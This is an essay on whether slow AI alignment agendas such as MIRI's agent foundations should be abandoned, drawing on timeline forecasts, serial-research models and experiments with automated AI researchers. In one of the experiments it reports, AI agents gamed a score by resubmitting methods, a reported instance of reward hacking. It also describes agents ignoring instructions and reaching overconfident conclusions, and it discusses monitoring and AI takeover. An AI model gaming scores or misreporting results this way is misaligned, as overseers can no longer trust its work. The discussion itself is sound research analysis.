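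A rough calculation shows how much the shared assumptions matter. Suppose 15 people have tried and failed, each had a 10% chance of success if the problem is soluble, and an observer initially gave it a 50% chance of being soluble. If the attempts were independent, that 50% falls to about 17%. If the 15 people thought so alike that their work amounted to three independent attempts, it falls only to about 42%. These numbers are invented, and the commenter's count of 10 to 20 is a guess, but someone who treats each researcher's failure as a separate test will become much too pessimistic.

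The commenter gave the example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. They spent decades looking for it because they all believed in absolute rest, and progress came when Einstein dropped that belief. Newton and Darwin also seemed to make sudden advances after long periods in which outsiders saw little progress.

These cases weaken any forecast that assumes the field will keep its past pace. They don't show that a breakthrough is likely within nine years, because all of them are famous successes, and a fair comparison would include problems on which nobody had a sudden insight. The ether case also lends MIRI some support, since it shows that a community with the wrong assumptions can waste decades, which MIRI did not think it had.

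Another commenter had argued with MIRI since 2011, at first because it seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident in the opposite direction. Soares's 2018 remark that nobody expected the research to die soon fits this complaint, although two earlier misjudgments would not prove that MIRI's later pessimism was also wrong.

The first reply also affects who should try next. If many earlier researchers failed because they shared an outlook, another researcher with that outlook has less to add, while someone who sees the problem differently has more reason to work on it than MIRI's general verdict suggests.

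### What became of the agent foundations researchers

MIRI continued its agent foundations research after the 2020 verdict but gave it up in 2024. Garrabrant and the rest of the team left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained in its newsletter that, as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Before the split, the leadership had considered redirecting the team, or keeping it legally part of MIRI but funded separately.

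The newsletter praised the team's work and did not criticize its theory. MIRI was withdrawing its funding because, as one employee wrote in the comments, the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The same employee still thought it was good on balance that the research existed.

One reader drafted an open letter against the decision, then changed their mind after talking to the team. The reader concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organisation with little hope for their work. The reader was helping them find a new legal and financial home, but the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a common programme.

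That summer Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no grant. He had spent much of his research time that year on discussions about the team's future and then on applications. He had opened an account for small monthly donations, and a commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level on offer to earn a salary. When an agenda's main employer decides that the work is too slow, the people who carry on may work even more slowly because they have to look for money.

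Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. Coming from people at MIRI, this advice makes sense if they thought MIRI had better uses for its money but that Demski, after years working on agent foundations, had nothing more useful to do. It would be strange advice if they thought nobody should work on the subject.

Demski planned to continue with what he calls the tiling agents programme, which is research into when a system that can modify itself will preserve chosen properties, such as the ones that make it safe. The broader question is when one intelligence can trust another that may be smarter and whose actions it can't predict in detail. He hoped the answers would help people decide when they can justifiably trust an AI.

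### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's public work in 2025 centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's June 2026 update, *Announcing*, lists television appearances, graphics for supporters to share, and six papers by the technical governance team.

Some alignment research remained at MIRI. In 2026, its *Team* page still listed Sam Eisenstat and Fallenstein, whose ideas had helped to start the 2017 directions, under "Research", alongside colleagues in governance and communications. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (Duleba, 2026) describes her move from MIRI into alignment research. Duleba built up MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Yudkowsky with the book. She left on good terms in early 2026 and began studying technical alignment full time with John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on how minds form abstract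 concepts.

When a reader was surprised that MIRI was doing any alignment research, Duleba replied that it had never stopped, although such research was now a much smaller part of its work. She added that the world would still need a technical solution, because "we don't want to halt AI research forever", but did not say that one would come soon. She changed jobs largely for personal reasons. She had too little to do after the book came out, and thought she had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to communications. She had spent years explaining MIRI's pessimism to the public, but did not take it as a reason to stay out of the field.

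### Sorting the statements

| Statement | Ground | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, December 2020 | Partly too slow for the deadline; execution, difficulty and flawed theory all remain possible causes | The 2017 directions, as the main effort of MIRI's leaders |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Too little time to find the ideas that work; not impossible in principle | Alignment of powerful AI in general |
| MIRI's update, January 2024 | Too slow for the deadline; policy and communications look more promising | The whole alignment field |
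| Soares and Yudkowsky, in the same update | Beyond people's present abilities | Technical alignment by people without cognitive enhancement |
| MIRI's newsletter, June 2024 | Too slow for the deadline | MIRI's support for its agent foundations team |
| MIRI, December 2024 | Too slow for the deadline; MIRI is well placed to inform the public | Alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere |

None of these statements claims that alignment is impossible or identifies an error in agent foundations. MIRI's reasons apply to other people who share both its timelines and its view of how slowly the research moves. The claim that MIRI was well placed to inform the public does not apply to them, and they have to judge for themselves how much weight to give Soares and Yudkowsky's doubts about human ability. The 2020 verdict is the hardest for outsiders to use because they know so little about what MIRI tried.

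### What secrecy kept from outsiders

MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018. Results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers had reported holding back from new ideas because they hadn't had time to think through the dangers, and they thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing up half-formed ideas would also have taken time from the research.

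Soares also listed the drawbacks of secrecy. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, it would get less feedback and do less to speed up other researchers, and keeping secrets would take work. He wasn't very worried about the effect on other researchers, because he thought they could wait for a clearer version of MIRI's work. He compared that work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into a few equations.

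That comparison assumes that the research succeeds. If a project fails before anyone has distilled it, outsiders get neither the equations nor the notebooks, and Soares's list of downsides doesn't include the loss of what others might learn from a failure. The public descriptions of the 2017 work mention its aims, its use of type theory and its main programming language, Haskell, but they don't describe a particular design and explain where it failed.

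Outsiders also can't tell how much competent effort went into the failed research. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, peaking in 2020, but those totals cover all its work. It may also have useful results that it never published. Soares said in 2018 that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working mainly on the new directions, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

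Secrecy may have contributed to the slow progress. Soares expected the policy to speed up research, whereas Demski came to think that secret work is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public work gets. Both were relying on their own impressions, and Demski was writing about secret research in general. If he is right, some of the slowness that Soares reported in 2020 came from how MIRI worked. A team that published as it went might then get further with the same ideas, but it would first have to learn what MIRI had kept secret.

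## If an agenda is too slow for one group's timelines, should others drop it?

A group that calls an agenda "too slow" is estimating both how long the work will take and how long remains before transformative AI. The university researcher considering whether to continue the lie detector work may disagree with either estimate, and informed people now disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive.

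### How far informed forecasts diverge

The newest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, leave very little time. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

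A panel of AI experts surveyed that spring expected far more time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

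The different definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel's AGI has to be on sale at a reasonable price, and the panel did not have to assume that development would continue without a deliberate slowdown. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more ability than the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues still give it at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%, approximate because it multiplies two medians).

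Other forecasts fall in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, on a definition that also requires robotic abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The panel answered about six months before the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues came out. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. The researchers estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical speed, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community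 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Long forecasts like the panel's also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but 18 months of faster-than-expected progress on measurable tasks can't show whether AI will need two more years or twenty to do the last parts of an expert's job.

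Individual forecasts also change quickly. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 less than three months after his group published its previous forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that spring. Metaculus's 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later in the year to February 2026. An outsider who reads a verdict from 2024 should therefore redo the comparison with a current forecast, which may make the agenda look better or worse than the group thought.

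### A twelve-year agenda under two forecasts

If the lie detector needs twelve more years of work, starting in January 2027, it would be ready in January 2039. On the expert panel's figures, there is about an 80% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then.

For a short-timelines forecast with dates beyond 2030, she can use Brendan Halstead's from the AI Futures Project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). He gave a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" will arrive by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. His forecast therefore implies at most a 20% chance that it still won't have arrived by January 2039.

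| Time the agenda needs from January 2027 | Chance of finishing before an Automated Coder (Halstead, August 2026) | Chance of finishing before AGI (expert panel, spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | more than 80% |
| 8 years | 20% | more than 80% |
| 12 years | at most 20% | about 80% |
| 23 years | at most 20% | about 60% |

The middle column is a little harsh, because an Automated Coder should come before AI that transforms the world, and a lie detector might still be useful in between. But Halstead made this forecast before the METR report, and in November he joined his colleagues in expecting a more advanced system in 2027.

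In the earlier model, joining the agenda is worth s × f. If s is 0.3, the twelve-year agenda is worth at most 0.06 on the short forecast and 0.24 on the long one. Someone whose best alternative is worth 0.1 should therefore leave on the short forecast and join on the long one. Two people who agree about every experiment the group ran can still be right to make opposite choices because their forecasts differ.

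If she trusts both forecasts equally, she should average the chances of finishing. Her f is then between 0.4 and 0.5, and the agenda is worth between 0.12 and 0.15, which is still more than her alternative is worth. She would be wrong to take a middle date for AGI, say 2035, and conclude that the agenda is hopeless because that date falls before 2039.

Her chance of finishing in time also depends on how uncertain she is about the length of the work. Suppose she thinks the detector is equally likely to need 3 years or 23. On the short forecast, her chance is between 20% and 30%, which is better than if she were sure it needed 12. Most of that chance comes from the case where the work is much easier than it looks. On the long forecast, the same uncertainty slightly lowers her chance, because it adds a case in which she finishes around 2050.

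### Steps that must follow one another

A larger team can speed up some research but not all of it. Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years by working in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of serial time, meaning calendar time that adding people cannot shorten. The whole job therefore takes 25 years, however many people join.

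He used the model to criticize researchers who speed up AI development a little and justify it by the alignment progress they make. If AGI is 26 years off and their work brings it two years closer, nobody finishes the serial pieces in time, even if the researchers complete all 900 person-years of the other work.

The same distinction shows when a small group's verdict should discourage a larger one. Suppose ten people estimate that the lie detector will take them twelve years. If the work consists of four three-year steps, each needing the results of the one before, forty people will also need twelve years, and their chance of finishing in time is still at most 20% on Halstead's forecast. If it consists of 120 person-years of separate tests, forty equally good people could finish in three years, with a 40% chance of being in time. If half of the twelve years is serial work and the rest can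 be divided, they need seven and a half years and have a chance of just over 20%.

Recruits may be less competent than the original researchers, however. In a more realistic version of his example, Soares imagined 1,800 people working for ten years to do the 900 parallel person-years, because only a tenth of them did the job correctly, and only half the time. If the ten original researchers were all competent and the thirty recruits were like Soares's 1,800, the recruits would do the work of only one and a half competent researchers. The separate tests would then take more than ten years instead of three. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that repeatedly doubling the number of researchers can't keep speeding up research in general by a constant proportion.

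Soares thinks that observing how present AI systems behave is mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once, and that theory is more serial. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often has to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to see their flaws, and he considered even 25 years fast for that. A lie detector could involve both kinds of work. Many people can test it on different models at the same time, but they may first need someone to work out what it means for a model to believe something.

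Extra people can sometimes speed up a serial step by attempting it in different ways. Suppose a step takes any one team either one year or five, with equal probability. A single team needs three years on average. If four teams try independently and the next step can start as soon as one succeeds, the average wait falls to 15 months. But extra teams help much less if they all have the same idea, and not at all if the step takes a fixed time, such as the years a student needs to learn the subject.

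Delays to serial work are also the hardest to make up. If everyone drops a parallel agenda because AI might arrive in 2030, and it doesn't, a funder can hire a large team in 2031 and make up much of the loss. A serial agenda that stops for four years finishes four years later, however much the funder spends. So someone often has to keep working on the agendas that look worst under a short forecast, in case the forecast is wrong.

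### Whether to work as if time is short

Some people accept that timelines may be long but think researchers should act as though they are short. They argue that if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared for it and AI will be more likely to take over, so each person's effort can prevent more harm. On this view, a twelve-year agenda is a poor choice even for someone who thinks it has a fair chance of finishing in time, because it helps only if AI arrives late, when each person's effort matters less.

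Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this. It compares scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much good the same effort would do in each, leaving aside how likely each is. Forethought accepts the two points in favour of short timelines, but adds that people who want to reduce the risk would have more resources and a better understanding of the problem if AI came later. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

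Forethought also makes a less familiar argument, that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would go well. If AI research is automated in 2027, institutions will have had little time to prepare, and a few people are more likely to seize control of most of the world's resources. If it is automated in 2045, authoritarian governments are more likely to lead in AI. Two researchers separately made rough estimates of the value of a future without takeover, and both rated it highest for automation in 2035. One researcher's estimate for 2035 was 29% higher than for 2027 and 93% higher than for 2045. The other's was 54% and 58% higher.

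A researcher would therefore need to cut the risk of takeover by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may manage this, and so should concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because they can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on a field that has had no time to train people. It tentatively recommends planning for 2045 to people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups.

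The twelve-year lie detector would be ready only for the 2045 scenario. By the two researchers' figures, preventing a takeover then is worth 67% or 98% as much as preventing one in 2027, which lowers the benefit b, held at 1 in the earlier model, by a third at most. But f differs by a factor of at least four between the two forecasts in the table. So if she is choosing between the detector and a quick project, her view of the forecasts should usually matter more than these differences in value.

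She should also ask how much she could achieve on a quick project. The company group could spend the next year testing unreleased models, and might reduce the risk noticeably if AI arrives in 2027. A theorist who would need three years to become useful at such testing could do very little by then, however valuable the work is for others to do. Forethought's figures are too sensitive to small changes to settle a close case. The researchers said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 scenario first.

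### When nothing quick would work

Long projects can also be worth pursuing without any optimism about timelines. Suppose a researcher believes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon, and that no available approach can make that less likely. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* points out that she should then work on a long project, even if the catastrophe will probably interrupt it, because it has a small chance of mattering and a quick project, by assumption, has none. The same reasoning would justify recruiting researchers and building the field.

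The argument is valid, but it assumes that nothing quick can help. Its writer does not believe this, and a commenter doubted that anyone could justify it. The commenter thought that hardly anyone had worked on near-term approaches, so few had been tried and found to fail.

The premise doesn't have to be so absolute, though. Suppose a twelve-year project has a 20% chance of getting its twelve years and a 10% chance of working if it does, so its overall chance of success is 2%. A quick project that matters only if AI arrives early, which is 80% likely here, needs a 2.5% chance of working to match that. If the chance of getting twelve years is instead 80%, as on the expert panel's forecast, the long project succeeds 8% of the time, and the quick one needs a 40% chance of working to match it. If the quick project would still be useful when AI arrives late, it needs only a 2% chance of working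 in the first case and 8% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that someone with long timelines can prefer the long project without thinking near-term work almost worthless, as someone with short timelines would have to.

It is hard to be that confident. Forethought describes several near-term methods for using weaker, trusted models to restrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring their behaviour or finding weaknesses in critical systems before an attacker does. Nobody knows how well these would work against a much more capable system, but that uncertainty doesn't show that their chance is below 2%. MIRI did not adopt the premise either, since it moved to policy work. A mathematician who can't help with either policy or monitoring models could still say that no near-term approach is open to *her*, and that weaker claim is enough for her own decision.

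### Mathematical research on a short deadline

Yudkowsky has argued that timelines are too short for agent foundations to have a significant effect. Defenders of mathematical safety research concede that it probably won't make AI safe within a few years, and they don't want it to displace more urgent work. But they think it can help before it is finished. Machine learning researchers now study several problems that theorists identified years earlier, and theoretical arguments have influenced policy discussions at AI companies. If that continues, an agenda does some good even if it is interrupted, and judging it only by whether it can be finished in time leaves out that benefit.

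They also argue that the objection assumes governments won't slow AI down, and they point out that short timelines make every approach less likely to work. The second point is true but doesn't help theory much, because AI arriving in 2030 would hurt a one-year project's chances far less than a twelve-year project's.

They also argue that there may be two deadlines instead of one. Present methods, regulation and human oversight might keep the first AGI systems under control for a decade or even two, and mathematics might be ready in time for the superhuman systems that follow. If they are right, many slow agendas would have enough time. But this argument conflicts with the November forecasts. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues cite predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more hardware. The argument is therefore strongest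 for someone who expects AI either to reach human level late or to improve slowly after that.

Their most practical reply is that work on the safety of language models is no longer badly underfunded, and that the people likely to contribute to mathematical safety aren't all equally suited to machine learning. If so, moving them would help the urgent work less than it would hurt the theory. Mathematics is also cheap because it needs little computing power.

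### Does the date change what to research?

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that timelines hardly affect which alignment research people should do. He estimated that developers would need about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best available alignment idea. If transformative AI is further off than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and improve their understanding, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For decisions about training new people, he thought the relevant period was about five years.

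Several commenters disagreed. One thought that if AI arrives within ten years, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's, and that methods for interpreting today's models might fail completely on another design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters, but said people should then forecast the design instead of the date. Another commenter compared AI with aviation, where scientists worked out the principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers built their aircraft. By that analogy, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the useful early theory may already exist, and someone who needs five years of training to contribute would be too late.

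The objection most relevant to the twelve-year agenda was that some research, such as work on defining agency, becomes useful only after a long time. Wentworth replied that the foundational work that matters usually solves problems that block many approaches at once, so each advance helps something more immediate. His own research on abstraction began in agent foundations, but he thought it might also help with tools for interpreting current models. He doubted that research was on the right track if it removed no shared obstacle. That may be too strict, since a theory could need several steps before any of it is useful. But an outsider can still usefully ask what a slow agenda would let other researchers do after its first two years that they can't do now.

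Even under Wentworth's own rule, the forecast date may matter now. In 2022, he could say that most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. When Lifland and colleagues gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, 2028 was less than 14 months away. Under his rule, researchers who believe that forecast should put the best existing ideas into use, while those who believe the expert panel should keep looking for better ones.

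Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, or if it has no fallback should AI arrive later. No single agenda has to pass both tests, because different people can prepare for different dates. But if the university researcher does take on the twelve-year lie detector, she could start with a set of labelled lies that any company can use to test its models. That might take her a year, and she could publish it before starting on the parts that need the other eleven.

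## Can AI researchers or a slowdown rescue work that humans cannot finish in time?

A group that calls its agenda too slow usually assumes that people will do the remaining work and that AI companies will continue at their present pace. By 2026 both assumptions were open to doubt, because AI systems had begun to do research and some companies had begun to talk about slowing down.

### Handing over an unfinished agenda

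Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that work nobody will finish in time may still be worth starting. At some point companies will have AI systems that can do alignment research, but people will only be able to point those systems at directions that somebody has already described clearly. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda could therefore serve as a prompt for a capable AI. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth doing.

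The better people already understand a line of research, the better they can steer an AI along it. Nesov therefore wanted as much partial progress as possible, particularly in agent foundations and decision theory, in the years or even months before AI takes over the work. This argument is less necessary to justify work on language model interpretability, which may be useful soon.

Unlike the defences of long projects in the previous section, the argument that AI could finish the work requires neither a fair chance that AI will arrive late nor a belief that nothing quick would work. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive in three years could accept it and start a twelve-year project tomorrow. But she would have to believe that the AI will be able to continue her work, that people can trust what it produces, and that it will finish soon enough to matter.

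One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research "by probably a factor of 10". The comment includes three reasons but no calculation. Time spent on theory can't be spent on testing current systems or on policy. If the theory is flawed, handing it to an AI might entrench the mistake. And people who have spent years on theory have a motive to believe that it still matters.

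Even if the estimate is right, some people should stay. In the earlier example, the twelve-year lie detector was worth 0.24 to someone who expected AI to arrive late. A tenfold cut would leave 0.024 for someone sure that AI will arrive within a few years, all of it from handing the work over to AI researchers. That person should leave if her best alternative is worth 0.1, but a theorist whose best alternative is worth 0.01 should stay.

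### Who would tell the AI researchers what to do

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out in the comments that AI researchers will pursue an agenda only if a company's leaders, or an AI they defer to, choose it. If the leaders don't respect the agenda, he wrote, "all the work will likely have been for nothing". He concluded that human researchers should concentrate on being credible and on having a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also advised them to build the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise AI researchers, and to put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. He admitted that some of this advice conflicts, because a large engineering project can be a good way to impress people.

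If Jurkovic is right, a public verdict can make an agenda less likely to be handed over to AI researchers. A company leader deciding whether to assign AI labour to agent foundations would find that MIRI had stopped funding it. MIRI's stated reason was that the work was too slow, which is a poor reason to withhold it from much faster researchers, but a busy leader may remember only that MIRI gave up on it.

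John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had identified the wrong decision-makers. He argued that no company had much of a lead, and that outsiders could direct AI researchers themselves as long as one company sold access to a nearly cutting-edge model. He advised people to learn how to use AI researchers well instead of trying to persuade company leaders. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have more computing power than outsiders, and expected them to reserve most of that power for their own research once AI could automate it. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might stop selling their best models if the models became too useful for cyberattacks. A ninety-day lag would then set outsiders back much further than it used to, because progress would be faster.

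Ruthenis's prediction has since partly come true. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post published by Tech Trenches in December 2026, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and was again holding back some newer models until it could better detect misuse. It released other strong models that autumn, so for now outsiders can pay to use a very capable AI researcher, but perhaps not the best one.

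### When everything speeds up together

Teixeira's other objection was that it "doesn't matter if we finish quicker if catastrophic ai is finished quickest". Suppose the lie detector needs twelve more years at today's pace, and transformative AI needs five. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the detector takes six years and transformative AI arrives in two and a half. The detector is still late, and would be late at any speed-up that applied equally to both. For the detector to be ready in time, work on it has to speed up at least 2.4 times as much as work on AI capabilities.

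Wentworth doubted that a lack of computing power would hold back alignment research, and he thought it silly to picture progress as two curves that depend on how much computing power each kind of research gets. His doubt weakens Teixeira's case for winning over company leaders, who control the computing power, but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which only compares how long two jobs take.

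There is some reason to expect capabilities research to speed up more than alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that capabilities researchers can train a model, score it, change something and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful AI.

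### Ten failures with a score

Some alignment problems already have good tests, though, and AI researchers have done well on them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such problems, including deception, jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that a model obeys) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth).

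For each problem, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance the method closed. It was averaged over three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

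On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

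Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus chip rental. A university could afford that, which supports Wentworth's view that outsiders can direct AI researchers themselves, at least when the experiments are this small.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues bears directly on Nesov's argument. They started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both kinds did about equally well, but all 60 runs began with a survey of existing human research, so the result doesn't show that AI researchers can do without human direction. When the experimenters removed that survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once.

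The published literature also shaped nearly everything the agents tried. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach that human researchers published in 2023. An idea that one person wrote up in a day added little. Nesov can take the influence of published work as support, since he expected existing research to steer AI researchers, but it also fits Charbel-Raphaël's worry that a mistaken agenda would steer them too.

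For AI to align its successors, weaker models must also be able to improve stronger ones. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The trial covered only those ten problems and a small difference in ability between the two models.

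Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to slow this kind of research down, because some failures may only appear after an AI has worked for days. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, which is the situation Teixeira described.

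### Two questions without a score

AI researchers have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is being used on data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and further credit for computing. The original researchers then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

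They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. This makes Jurkovic's advice to leave engineering until later look sensible.

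The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for about 42 hours but stopped after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their fee budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction.

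The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". A company that gave an old agenda to agents like this one might soon get a confident but baseless report that the agenda can't work.

A half-finished agenda might have helped the agents see which approach deserved more persistence and what would settle the question. In this experiment, the researchers deliberately gave no hints. But the agents ignored plain instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so they might have ignored an agenda too.

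Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Companies have released stronger models since, so these results are better evidence of what AI researchers could do in the summer of 2026 than of what they will manage in 2027.

### What AI labour could finish

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Chen and colleagues tested something close to a crisp task. Kirgis and colleagues tested fuzzier work that experts could still judge, since the reviewers easily recognised that the papers were bad.

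Most agendas contain some tasks whose results are easy to check and others whose results are not. For the lie detector, AI researchers could quickly try thousands of ways to catch more of a set of labelled lies. Working out what it means for a model to believe something is much fuzzier, and no score would show that they had got it right. In agent foundations, an AI might soon prove a theorem about when an agent can trust its successor, and a mathematician could check the proof. But the proof wouldn't show whether the theorem's definition of trust fits any AI that companies will build.

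For the fuzzy part, a wrong answer may be worse than none, because a company with a faulty lie detector may deploy a model that it might have held back if it knew it had no detector. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain in the systems' research will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on the same mistaken theory of how it behaves. Someone who counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident. Researchers in other sciences usually discover such mistakes in time, but a developer might discover this one only after deploying the model.

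Bowkis and colleagues also list choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise. That supports Nesov's reluctance to leave that choice to AI, though they don't think human judgement on such tasks is reliable either.

One commenter on Nesov's post suggested that, if AI help is coming soon, the most useful things to leave for it are a way to check whether an approach works and some evidence of whether it will. The university researcher's labelled lies would be a start. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalize, so it would help if she collected lies from several quite different situations and hid one set from the AI.

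### How much time a slowdown buys

Postponing transformative AI would give a slow agenda more time, so a verdict of "too slow" can support a call for delay, as it did when MIRI sought an international halt.

However, the delay has to be long compared with the work. Suppose a slowdown pushes back every possible arrival date by two years. The lie detector, due in January 2039, would then have the same chance of being finished in time as if it were due in January 2037 without a slowdown. On Brendan Halstead's forecast from the previous section, that chance is still at most 20%. The slowdown would have to last nine years to raise it to 40%.

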